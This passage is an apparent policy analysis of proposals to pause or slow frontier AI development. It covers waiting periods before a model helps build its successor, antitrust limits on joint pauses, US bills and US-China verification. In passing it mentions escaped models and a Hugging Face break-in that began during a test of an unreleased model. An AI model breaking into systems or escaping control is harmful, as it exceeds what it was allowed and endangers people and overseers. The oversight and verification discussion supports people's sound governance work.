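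Suppose instead that A had used its new model and become far more capable than everyone else. That could be worse for the public than A losing the race, because A's staff might not understand what they had built. The same would be true of B if A stopped and B went on. As with an escaped model, one developer could cause the disaster, so the danger depends heavily on how the least careful company handles the acceleration.

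For this reason, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for ways to slow automated AI development across the whole field. According to Scientific American, Anthropic had suggested "a global coordination mechanism" in June and said a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Amodei's proposed speed limit is milder than the halt in the example. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. In the meantime, the developer could keep using its older models, and people would have time to study the new one.

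In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the wait to "a control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Amodei has called full self-improvement, with no human involvement, dangerous and ill-advised for any company. He says current models can't do it but may be able to in the near future.

Anthropic's own trial imposes a much shorter wait of 14 days before any newly trained model that advances the frontier can work on its successors. Safety work is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait, and that Amodei thinks even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting on the next generation.

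The length of the wait limits how many times a year a new model can help build a better one. If each model has to wait 90 days before helping with the next, this can happen about four times a year. A 60-day wait allows about six, and a 14-day wait about 26. Training also takes time, so the real numbers would be lower.

Anthropic's recent pace shows how much the length of the wait might matter. Under a 14-day rule, the company could have begun research with the model it finished training in July by mid-August at the latest, a delay that would have affected it little. Under a 90-day rule, it would have had to wait until around October, when it had already finished one successor and was finishing or had just finished another. It would therefore have had to build at least one new generation without using the previous one.

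A lone developer also loses less of its lead from a waiting period than from a complete halt. Suppose A works at 1.5 times the ordinary pace with its older models and could work at twice the ordinary pace with its new one. If B ignores the rule and works at twice the ordinary pace, a 90-day wait reduces A's lead from 120 days to 75, while a 14-day wait reduces it only to 113. This may help explain why Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait by itself and wants a law to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone.

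The safety exemption is the easiest part to abuse. A better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning might count as safety work, but it could also make the next model more capable. But without the exemption, developers couldn't use their best models to study the dangers that led to the pause. A rule could allow the work but require the developer to keep any improvement out of new models until the pause ended, though someone would then have to trace where each improvement came from.

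Lawmakers would also have to define what counts as a new model. Developers keep training models after pretraining, and much of the recent progress has come from those later stages. If only a new pretraining run triggered the waiting period, a company could keep improving an old model and never have to wait. But if every small update triggered it, the company might never be able to use its current model.

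Le Pogam's complaint that nobody has explained who would restrain the regulator is especially relevant to an agency that can extend the wait. An official could make a company lose its lead by adding a few weeks, or help a favoured rival by not adding them. A law could reduce this risk by capping each extension and requiring the agency to publish its reasons, but companies would still have a strong incentive to lobby the agency.

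Critics also point out that Google has not slowed down. Freedom Bunker quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". If Google uses each new model immediately, Anthropic's 14-day wait does little to slow the field. That is a good argument for applying the rule to Google too, but a weaker one against Anthropic's trial, which has little downside and could reveal problems with the exemption before a law depends on it.

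### If the acceleration is weaker than it looks

A pause aimed at recursive self-improvement would be premature if the recent acceleration in AI capabilities were about to fade. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to models trained to reason before answering. Such an advance can speed up progress for a while even if AI did little of the research.

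Several obstacles could also keep AI from accelerating its own development much further. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists three: new ideas may become harder to find, developers may have to retrain each model from scratch, and experiments may need too much computing power. It concludes that none is decisive and that much faster progress remains a real possibility. METR saw no major obstacle over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

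According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The unreleased models make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate, though Mowshowitz notes that a sceptic looking only at public models could still argue this.

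Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation of compounding progress points to superintelligence within a year. One year's doubling is weak evidence for such rapid progress, especially when experiments still depend on a limited supply of chips. The doubling better supports preparing to slow down, since developers might have only a few months to do so if she is right.

A larger speed-up would strengthen the case for a pause, but a developer that paused alone would also lose more ground. At 1.15 times the ordinary pace, B would complete about 104 ordinary days of research during A's 90-day halt, leaving A about 16 days ahead. At three times the ordinary pace, A would fall five months behind.

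### If the leader has time to spare

The lower rows of the table may overstate how much A loses by stopping alone. B is behind, so it may not yet have a model that can double its pace. If B gets one only after A's 90-day pause ends, the first row is more accurate and A keeps its lead.

A may also increase its lead before it pauses. If it first uses its model to do research at twice the ordinary pace for 90 days, while B works at the ordinary pace, A will be 210 days ahead. It can then pause for 90 days and still be 120 days ahead. But this plan requires A to run the dangerous process before it pauses. It works only if A can tell when to stop, and its staff may have less time to judge each new model as the research speeds up.

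A lead also gives a developer less time once everyone speeds up. If B works at twice the ordinary pace, it can close a 120-day lead in 60 days. The leading developer would then have half as long to finish its safety work before rivals caught up, even with the same technical advantage.

The leader may not know how far ahead it is. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model. Such evidence is hard to get, because rivals may use their strongest models internally for months before anyone outside hears of them. If A believes it is four months ahead but is only two months ahead, a 90-day halt will put it a month behind, even if B never speeds up.

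### If a rival keeps using its model in secret

A developer can break a waiting period without launching anything, by letting its researchers keep using the new model. In the example where older models speed research up to 1.5 times the ordinary pace and a new one doubles the ordinary pace, a company that cheated for 90 days would gain the equivalent of 45 days of ordinary research on rivals that obeyed. Outsiders might see nothing unusual until the company's next release.

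Embedded evaluators could make this harder, especially if they could see which models the company's researchers were using. They should find it easier to establish whether a model did any research during the wait than how much it sped research up. METR's assessment took 78 days, even with what it called "unprecedented access" to Anthropic's data. Amodei wants models to wait 60 to 90 days, so an evaluator who started from scratch each time might not finish before the developer could resume.

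Rivals would also have to trust the evaluators' findings without seeing all the evidence. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR depends on donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. That independence should help rivals trust its findings, but they would learn little if the company under review could redact most of them.

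### Why an agreement would change the security problem

A developer that obeys the waiting period still has to protect the model it isn't using, because someone who stole the weights could use them for AI research immediately, while the developer was still waiting.

Under Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, members of "a credible industry-wide safety regime" would have to protect their weights only from outsiders, not from one another.

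Theft is dangerous mainly because of what the thief might do with the model. If B has accepted the same waiting period and safeguards as A, and someone can check that it obeys, B should handle A's model about as safely as A would. The theft would still be a crime and hurt A's business, but would add much less to the risk of catastrophe. If B has accepted no rules, A has to assume that B would remove the safeguards and use the model immediately.

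How much an agreement helps depends on who joins. If only American companies took part, they could worry less about one another but would still need defences against foreign states, which are probably the strongest attackers. If those states also joined and accepted checks, the remaining attackers would be weaker, and the security required could fall substantially. Full protection against the best-equipped states may not be achievable yet, so an agreement with them could reduce the threat in a way that extra spending on security could not.

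B's promise to wait has to be credible. If A relaxed its defences because of that promise, and B then stole the model and used it in secret, A would have been safer without the agreement. Developers would therefore need reliable checks before relaxing their defences, and A would probably keep strong defences anyway to protect its trade secrets.

A developer that paused alone could not relax its precautions at all. As long as the pause covered internal research and the weights stayed secure, the company's own models could not speed up its work beyond what its staff could understand. Rivals' models would keep helping to build their successors, though, and the developer might no longer lead the field when it resumed.

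## Whether companies may lawfully agree to stop, or be made to

A developer that pauses alone faces little risk under American antitrust law, which protects competition between companies. If several developers agree to pause together, their customers could sue them, even if the pause is for safety. A government order would remove that risk, but no US federal law yet gives officials clear power to stop a model for crossing a capability threshold.

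### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court has long read this to ban only unreasonable restraints, and courts use two main tests to identify them.

Under the rule of reason, a court examines an agreement's purpose and effects, and weighs its benefits to competition against its harms. Other agreements are illegal per se, so a court condemns them without considering any justification. These include price fixing and output restrictions, in which competitors agree to limit what they develop, make or sell. Three cement makers that agreed to shut their kilns for a month would be restricting output.

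Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could find a joint pause illegal per se, because direct competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

There are also arguments for the gentler test, the rule of reason. Courts may hesitate to condemn a type of arrangement they have rarely seen, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). Developers could use this argument, since a joint safety pause would be new. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to an output restriction because sports teams must agree on some rules to have anything to sell. That reasoning suits developers less well, because they already sell AI without pausing together.

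*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests instead that a professional body like the American Medical Association could forbid its members to build unsafe AI. It claims only that lawyers could plausibly argue that the rule of reason applies, and only if the body's standard didn't directly affect prices or output. A ban on careless testing might meet that condition, but an order to stop training probably would not.

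Developers could still lose under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might therefore give no weight to proof that a pause made people safer. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product.

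### Which designs carry the most legal risk

Felstead applies these rules to the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme.

| Design | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A law requires developers to pause | Little or none | Obeying the law is not a conspiracy |
| Each developer decides for itself | Low | There is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor | Considerable, but easier to defend | One developer's failed test stops another's work, though an independent auditor applies objective tests |
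| Developers sign a contract with one another | Highest | They directly promise to restrict output |

A company can lawfully stop after hearing that another has stopped, as long as it decides for itself. Courts have refused to treat such unspoken coordination as an agreement, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's overlapping but uncoordinated halts in the summer of 2026 carried little legal risk.

A pause becomes easier to challenge in court as it becomes more reliable. One developer can trust another to stop if the other has made a firm commitment, accepts checks and faces a penalty for cheating. Each of these is also evidence of an agreement between them and of its terms.

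Developers may be able to warn one another about a dangerous model without agreeing to halt. Felstead considers it unlikely that exchanging incident reports or testing one another's models would raise serious antitrust concerns. In the earlier example, the auditor could tell B and C that model M had failed its biology test and leave each to decide what to do, but A would have no assurance that either would stop. The antitrust risk would increase if B and C went on to discuss release dates.

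A promise in OpenAI's charter shows how easily a company could cross this line. OpenAI says it will "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but the rival would presumably have to accept the help, and Felstead thinks the resulting arrangement might be an illegal agreement.

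### The lawsuit over the September statements

Four chatbot subscribers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They sued on 18 September, six days after Amodei called for the frontier to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea within nine hours of his call (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

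The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing its own work for safety (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for rules (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Their case depends on showing that the companies made an agreement with one another.

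The public statements look like weak evidence of that. The executives endorsed a general direction without announcing how much any company would slow down or for how long, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details still needed work. The plaintiffs also point to the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, but it asked the government to act.

Even a weak case can discourage companies, because a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can usually collect three times the actual loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a court decides that a three-month pause made their subscriptions worth 10% less. The loss would be $120 million and the damages $360 million, before legal costs and any claims by state attorneys general.

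Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements in a reply quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, but said OpenAI did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting to give the public confidence in its safety.

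Altman is right about much of what OpenAI had promised. As Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* points out, a company can admit embedded evaluators without coordinating with its competitors. It can also slow its own training. But his statement does not show that OpenAI could lawfully agree with Anthropic that both would stop.

### How a joint pause could become lawful

Congress could pass an exemption. An existing law on joint research requires courts to judge some collaborations under the rule of reason and lets them limit damages to the actual loss, which would be $120 million in the example. The law excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead proposes a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

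The Law Reform Institute has drafted a broader exemption, modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. It would protect the exchange of "information or assistance" about the risks of frontier models. That wording clearly covers A's warning to B, but it may not cover B's promise to stop.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, could act sooner by issuing guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since asked the public what should replace them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged the agencies to cover AI safety in the replacement. Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states how it would probably respond.

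Reviving the old guidelines unchanged would not protect a field-wide pause. They offered a safe zone to collaborators with no more than 20% of a market, or to joint research that had at least three independent rivals. If every frontier developer paused together, the group would have nearly the whole market and no independent rivals.

Guidance also can't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, courts may find the guidance persuasive, but it controls only the agencies' own enforcement decisions.

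Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many would welcome guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, argues in DT Next that a small group of companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

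This is a good reason to prefer a legal requirement, as Alaga and Schuett do in the long run. If a statute required developers to pause, they would not need an agreement with one another, and so would not need an exemption.

### What existing laws can stop

The European Union comes closest to having such a power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must test them and reduce any systemic risks. If a developer fails to do so, the Commission can require changes, restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

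The Commission can therefore halt a release, but it acts against one provider at a time. If A's model were too dangerous, B could keep selling its own unless the Commission had grounds to act against that one too. The power to restrict or recall a model applies to the European market, so the Commission has no obvious way to make an American company stop training a model in Texas or using it internally.

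Several American states, including California, New York and Illinois, now have frontier AI laws. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not let officials order a developer to stop a model.

California can still give some legal force to a company's own promise. If A's published framework says A will halt at a threshold and A carries on, the state can seek a penalty. The duty falls only on A, and A can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A $1 million penalty is also a weak deterrent for a company with billions of dollars at stake.

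A company may be able to keep its strictest promises out of the document it writes for regulators. OpenAI publishes a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements. Its instruction to halt development at the Critical level is in a separate Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says includes practices that go beyond the law. California might therefore find it harder to enforce that instruction than a promise in the governance framework.

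New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's. As in California, the law places no duty on rivals when one company's model crosses a danger threshold, and the state cannot order a general halt.

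### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter article, describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities during training and deployment, give an internal team the power to verify its controls, submit to an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the process.

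The accord has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It does not require a company to stop when its own model crosses a threshold, let alone when a competitor's does. AI Central says that every signatory already had such controls, and that the companies had been publicly asking for stronger rules than the ones they signed.

The accord may matter more later, because it says its measures may eventually belong in law. A law requiring independent auditors would at least provide people who could raise an alarm, but someone would still need the authority to act on it.

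### Why the administration opposes slowing down

The Trump administration favours light regulation because it wants American AI to develop faster than China's. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argues that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agrees, saying democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. Trump himself dismisses the danger, calling the idea that AI could take over the world or destroy humanity "a HOAX".

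Officials also suspect the companies' motives. By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had said in September that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted protection from new competitors.

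This is the familiar worry about regulatory capture. But a rule can help the companies that ask for it and still prevent an accident, so the worry doesn't refute the safety argument.

The Justice Department has been more open to talks. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, thinks existing law allows some cooperation on safety, and he offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats, which could help developers exchange warnings but offers little guidance on whether they can agree to delay a model. The department was reportedly considering new guidance.

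Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. They can lawfully do so if each company decides alone, but that kind of pause is the easiest for rivals to exploit.

### Congress in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law that would stop a model at a capability threshold. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

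Apart from the Sanders and Casar ban, the AI Kill Switch Act would come closest to creating a power to halt. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

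The bill responds to incidents rather than capability thresholds. It covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in helped prompt the bill, but it began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends, but in late November it was still in committee.

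Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers transparency, audits and incident reports. Its original version would have stopped states from adding their own obligations in these areas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to require disclosure and audits when AI helps build new models. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes.

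House Republicans have little time left to pass a version they prefer. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that they hope to approve a bill from the summer, co-written by Obernolte, before the new Congress begins on 3 January. The bill would give a centre in the Commerce Department $100 million a year to develop and test safety rules.

Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Democratic leaders promise quick action on AI and that Ted Cruz, the Republican who now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

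Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans. A law on audits or incident reports might win that much support, but one that created a power to halt every frontier developer would probably pass only if Trump changed his mind.

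## Whether a field-wide pause could be checked, and reach China and open models

Even if Congress gave officials the power to halt every American frontier developer, Chinese companies could keep training their models. A field-wide pause would need China's agreement, and each government would want proof that the other's companies had stopped.

In September, Amodei proposed that the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He set out four levels of agreement, and each suits a different danger.

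| Level of agreement | Danger it suits best | What inspectors would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow dangerous uses | Biological and chemical weapons | How released models answer dangerous requests, and what published models can do once someone removes their refusals |
| Shared testing | Offensive cyber ability and autonomous replication | Models before release, including those that a company uses only internally |
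| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | AI that speeds up AI research | Which models a company's researchers use, and how it divides its computing power |
| Full pause | Any of these, if narrower precautions fail | Every large training run, including runs in secret data centres |

A ban on narrow uses looks the most achievable, because neither the US nor the Chinese government wants terrorists to have a new pathogen. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, reports that Amodei told CBS News the two countries could probably sign a treaty against AI-assisted bioterrorism, but would not say the same of any other treaty.

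Shared testing suits dangers that cross borders, because a model that escaped from a company in either country could attack computers in both. The speed limit would extend the kind of waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose to China. A full pause would suit a model that no developer could safely run, but Amodei calls an agreement on one "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

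### What inspectors could see

Released models are the easiest to check. Anyone with an account can ask a hosted model for forbidden help, and anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without its developer's permission. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Outsiders could therefore check much of a ban on releasing models that give such help, but they would not see a government using a model in secret.

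Shared testing before release requires more trust. A company could hand over a weaker copy of its model or hide its best one. Chinese testers inside an American company might also learn how to build a better model, as might American testers inside a Chinese company. The two governments could more easily exchange test methods and each test its own companies' models, but each would then depend on the other's honesty.

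The speed limit would be even harder to check. Amodei models it on SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, the policy analyst Aditya Sinha objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. He points to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because other countries could not detect underground tests from a distance.

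Evaluators embedded in the company could see more, which is why Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Sinha replies that bank examiners work for the regulator, while an AI company invites its evaluators, signs their contract and keeps a narrow power to redact what they publish.

That weakness would matter more between countries than within one. The Chinese government would have little reason to accept an American nonprofit's word that Anthropic had stopped, and the US government would have little reason to trust a Chinese evaluator at DeepSeek. Each would want its own inspectors, or neutral ones, inside the other country's most secret laboratories.

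### What nobody can yet verify

Checking a company's computing records might reveal fewer of its secrets to inspectors than watching its staff would. Each data centre could keep a log of what its chips computed, sealed so that nobody could alter it later. Inspectors could then choose a few hours at random, repeat the work on equipment they trusted and compare the results. A company that logged a training run as ordinary use by customers would risk being caught at every inspection.

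Repeating the work, however, requires the model's weights and data, which both countries want to keep from each other. The inspectors would need a sealed facility that neither side could tamper with or copy from. The logs would also not cover chips that the company had never declared.

Jeremie Harris told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt with confidence does not exist today. Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, which wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government. If he is right, governments could now check compliance with some narrow bans, but a full pause would depend largely on trust.

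Verification can be imperfect, but it has to make cheating so slow that a cheater gains little before the pause ends. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country owns a million advanced chips and a frontier training run needs 100,000 of them for 100 days. If inspectors can account for 90% of the chips, the missing 100,000 could complete a secret run in 100 days. If they can account for 98%, the missing 20,000 would need 500 days.

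Better training methods would gradually weaken this protection. If methods became three times as efficient after a year, those 20,000 chips could do the same run in about 167 days. Inspectors would then have to find more of the missing chips, or the governments would have to accept a shorter pause.

The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article, proposes slowing down first so that there is time to build defences against covert development. This avoids waiting for the technology to check a pause, but only if somebody is willing to slow down before that technology exists. American companies may be able to, because they are ahead.

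### How far behind Chinese developers are

The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from late 2026, adds about two months to that estimate because Epoch counts from public release. American companies often wait months to release their strongest models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

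Other estimates are similar. In November 2026, Amodei said the American lead was rarely more than six to twelve months. In December 2025, AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, and most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese. AISI's July 2026 estimate for cyber tasks alone was four to seven months.

Chinese developers rely partly on American models to keep up. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks Chinese companies close about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

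ChinaTalk uses the broader term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Companies a few months behind can also buy training tasks and data at a fraction of the original price, copy published ideas and perhaps steal secret ones.

American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic's early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though the company expects attackers to find ways around them. Even when a company hides a model's reasoning, customers can see the actions the model takes when it writes software. Chinese companies seem to have learned most from this kind of work and to be closest to the frontier in it. This is worrying because the same skills help with hacking and AI research.

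### How long American companies could pause

The simplest estimate assumes that Chinese companies keep their usual pace while American ones stop or work at half speed. A cautious government might also want to resume at full speed while American companies were still a few months ahead.

| American lead at the start | Full stop until China draws level | Full stop until the lead is 3 months | Half speed until China draws level | Half speed until the lead is 3 months |
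|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 3 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 4 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 6 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 9 months | 24 months | 18 months |

By Epoch's average, American companies could all pause for about four months and keep a three-month lead. A four-month pause would be far longer than any halt of 2026, but probably too short to solve an open-ended alignment problem.

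The table may be too pessimistic, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from during a pause. ChinaTalk estimates that without learning from American models, they would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of about seven. On those figures, they would need seven to 14 months to match the best American models from before the pause, depending on how much more they could learn from models already released.

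Limiting computing power would also shorten American companies' lead by less than one might expect. If 16 times the computing power gives a 13-month lead, and each doubling adds the same amount, then American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about three and a quarter months of that lead. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with staying ahead than many people think, and that the United States might be able to regulate without an agreement with China.

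According to the article, delaying releases is even less of a concern. If American companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to copy it, and the real gap might hardly change. But the delay would not reduce the risks from accidents during training or from AI that speeds up research.

All of these estimates are based on Chinese companies' past progress. If one of them learned to use AI to double its pace, it would close a seven-month lead in three and a half months if American companies stopped completely. A longer lead also matters less for weakest-link risks such as misuse by customers.

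### Models already in circulation

A worldwide pause would leave the strongest existing open-weight model in use, and people could keep improving it. Adding a skill to a finished model usually takes far less computing than training a model from scratch, so inspectors who watched only large data centres would miss much of this work.

New releases of open models would be easier to police because they happen in public. Governments could forbid developers to publish weights above an agreed level of ability, and anyone could check whether a new open model exceeded it. Governments would have to agree on the level before such a model appeared.

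The pause would also have to reach other countries. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75% and China's at 15%, so an agreement between the two would cover about 90% of it. But some Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, and inspectors who visited only sites in China would not see how those companies used it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

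Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" in its attack on his September proposal. This is a newspaper's view of an American executive's essay, though, and the Chinese government agreed to talks with Washington later that month.

After President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text uses "AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

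In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. That would be a modest start on Amodei's shared testing, but neither government has promised to slow anything.

Even the incident channel needs more work. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental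 cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have met that standard.

The US and China have a few earlier agreements to build on. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss military uses of AI, and that November the two countries agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He said China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up.

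Harris doesn't expect a treaty either, partly because the Senate would have to ratify it. He thinks a deal is more likely to follow a disaster that kills many people, when Trump and Xi might negotiate a halt directly. It would then help to have the inspection technology ready.

### The dispute over export controls

Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, crack down on distillation and protect model weights better. He argues that a larger lead gives democracies "breathing room" to slow down. He expects that if they slowed by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead, take the risks American companies were avoiding, and perhaps give China military dominance.

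The estimates of China's lag support part of this argument. If Chinese companies had less computing power, they would probably take longer to catch up, so American companies could pause for longer. Inspectors would also have fewer chips to count in China.

Critics think the same measures make an agreement less likely. Shultz says Amodei is inflaming tensions with the country America most needs to work with on AI safety, and implying without evidence that people in China don't care about losing control of AI. MacCarthy and Schonander give a reason to doubt that implication, noting that an important Chinese technical committee has published a realistic assessment of Chinese models' weaknesses.

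In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci accepts that the controls may be sound but objects to giving them such prominence. He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat. He would start instead from what both countries stand to lose.

Sinha bases his criticism on a mathematical model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the trailing country speeds up to overtake it. Sinha reports that this ends when the trailing country becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when it has fewer chips. He quotes Trump's line "Whoever wins AI, wins" and says that talk of winning everything makes agreement harder.

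Chips matter more in a simpler calculation. Suppose the leader has paused, a sprint carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, and winning the race is worth 100 points to the trailing country. The 15% is the figure Sinha says the researchers use, and the other numbers are invented.

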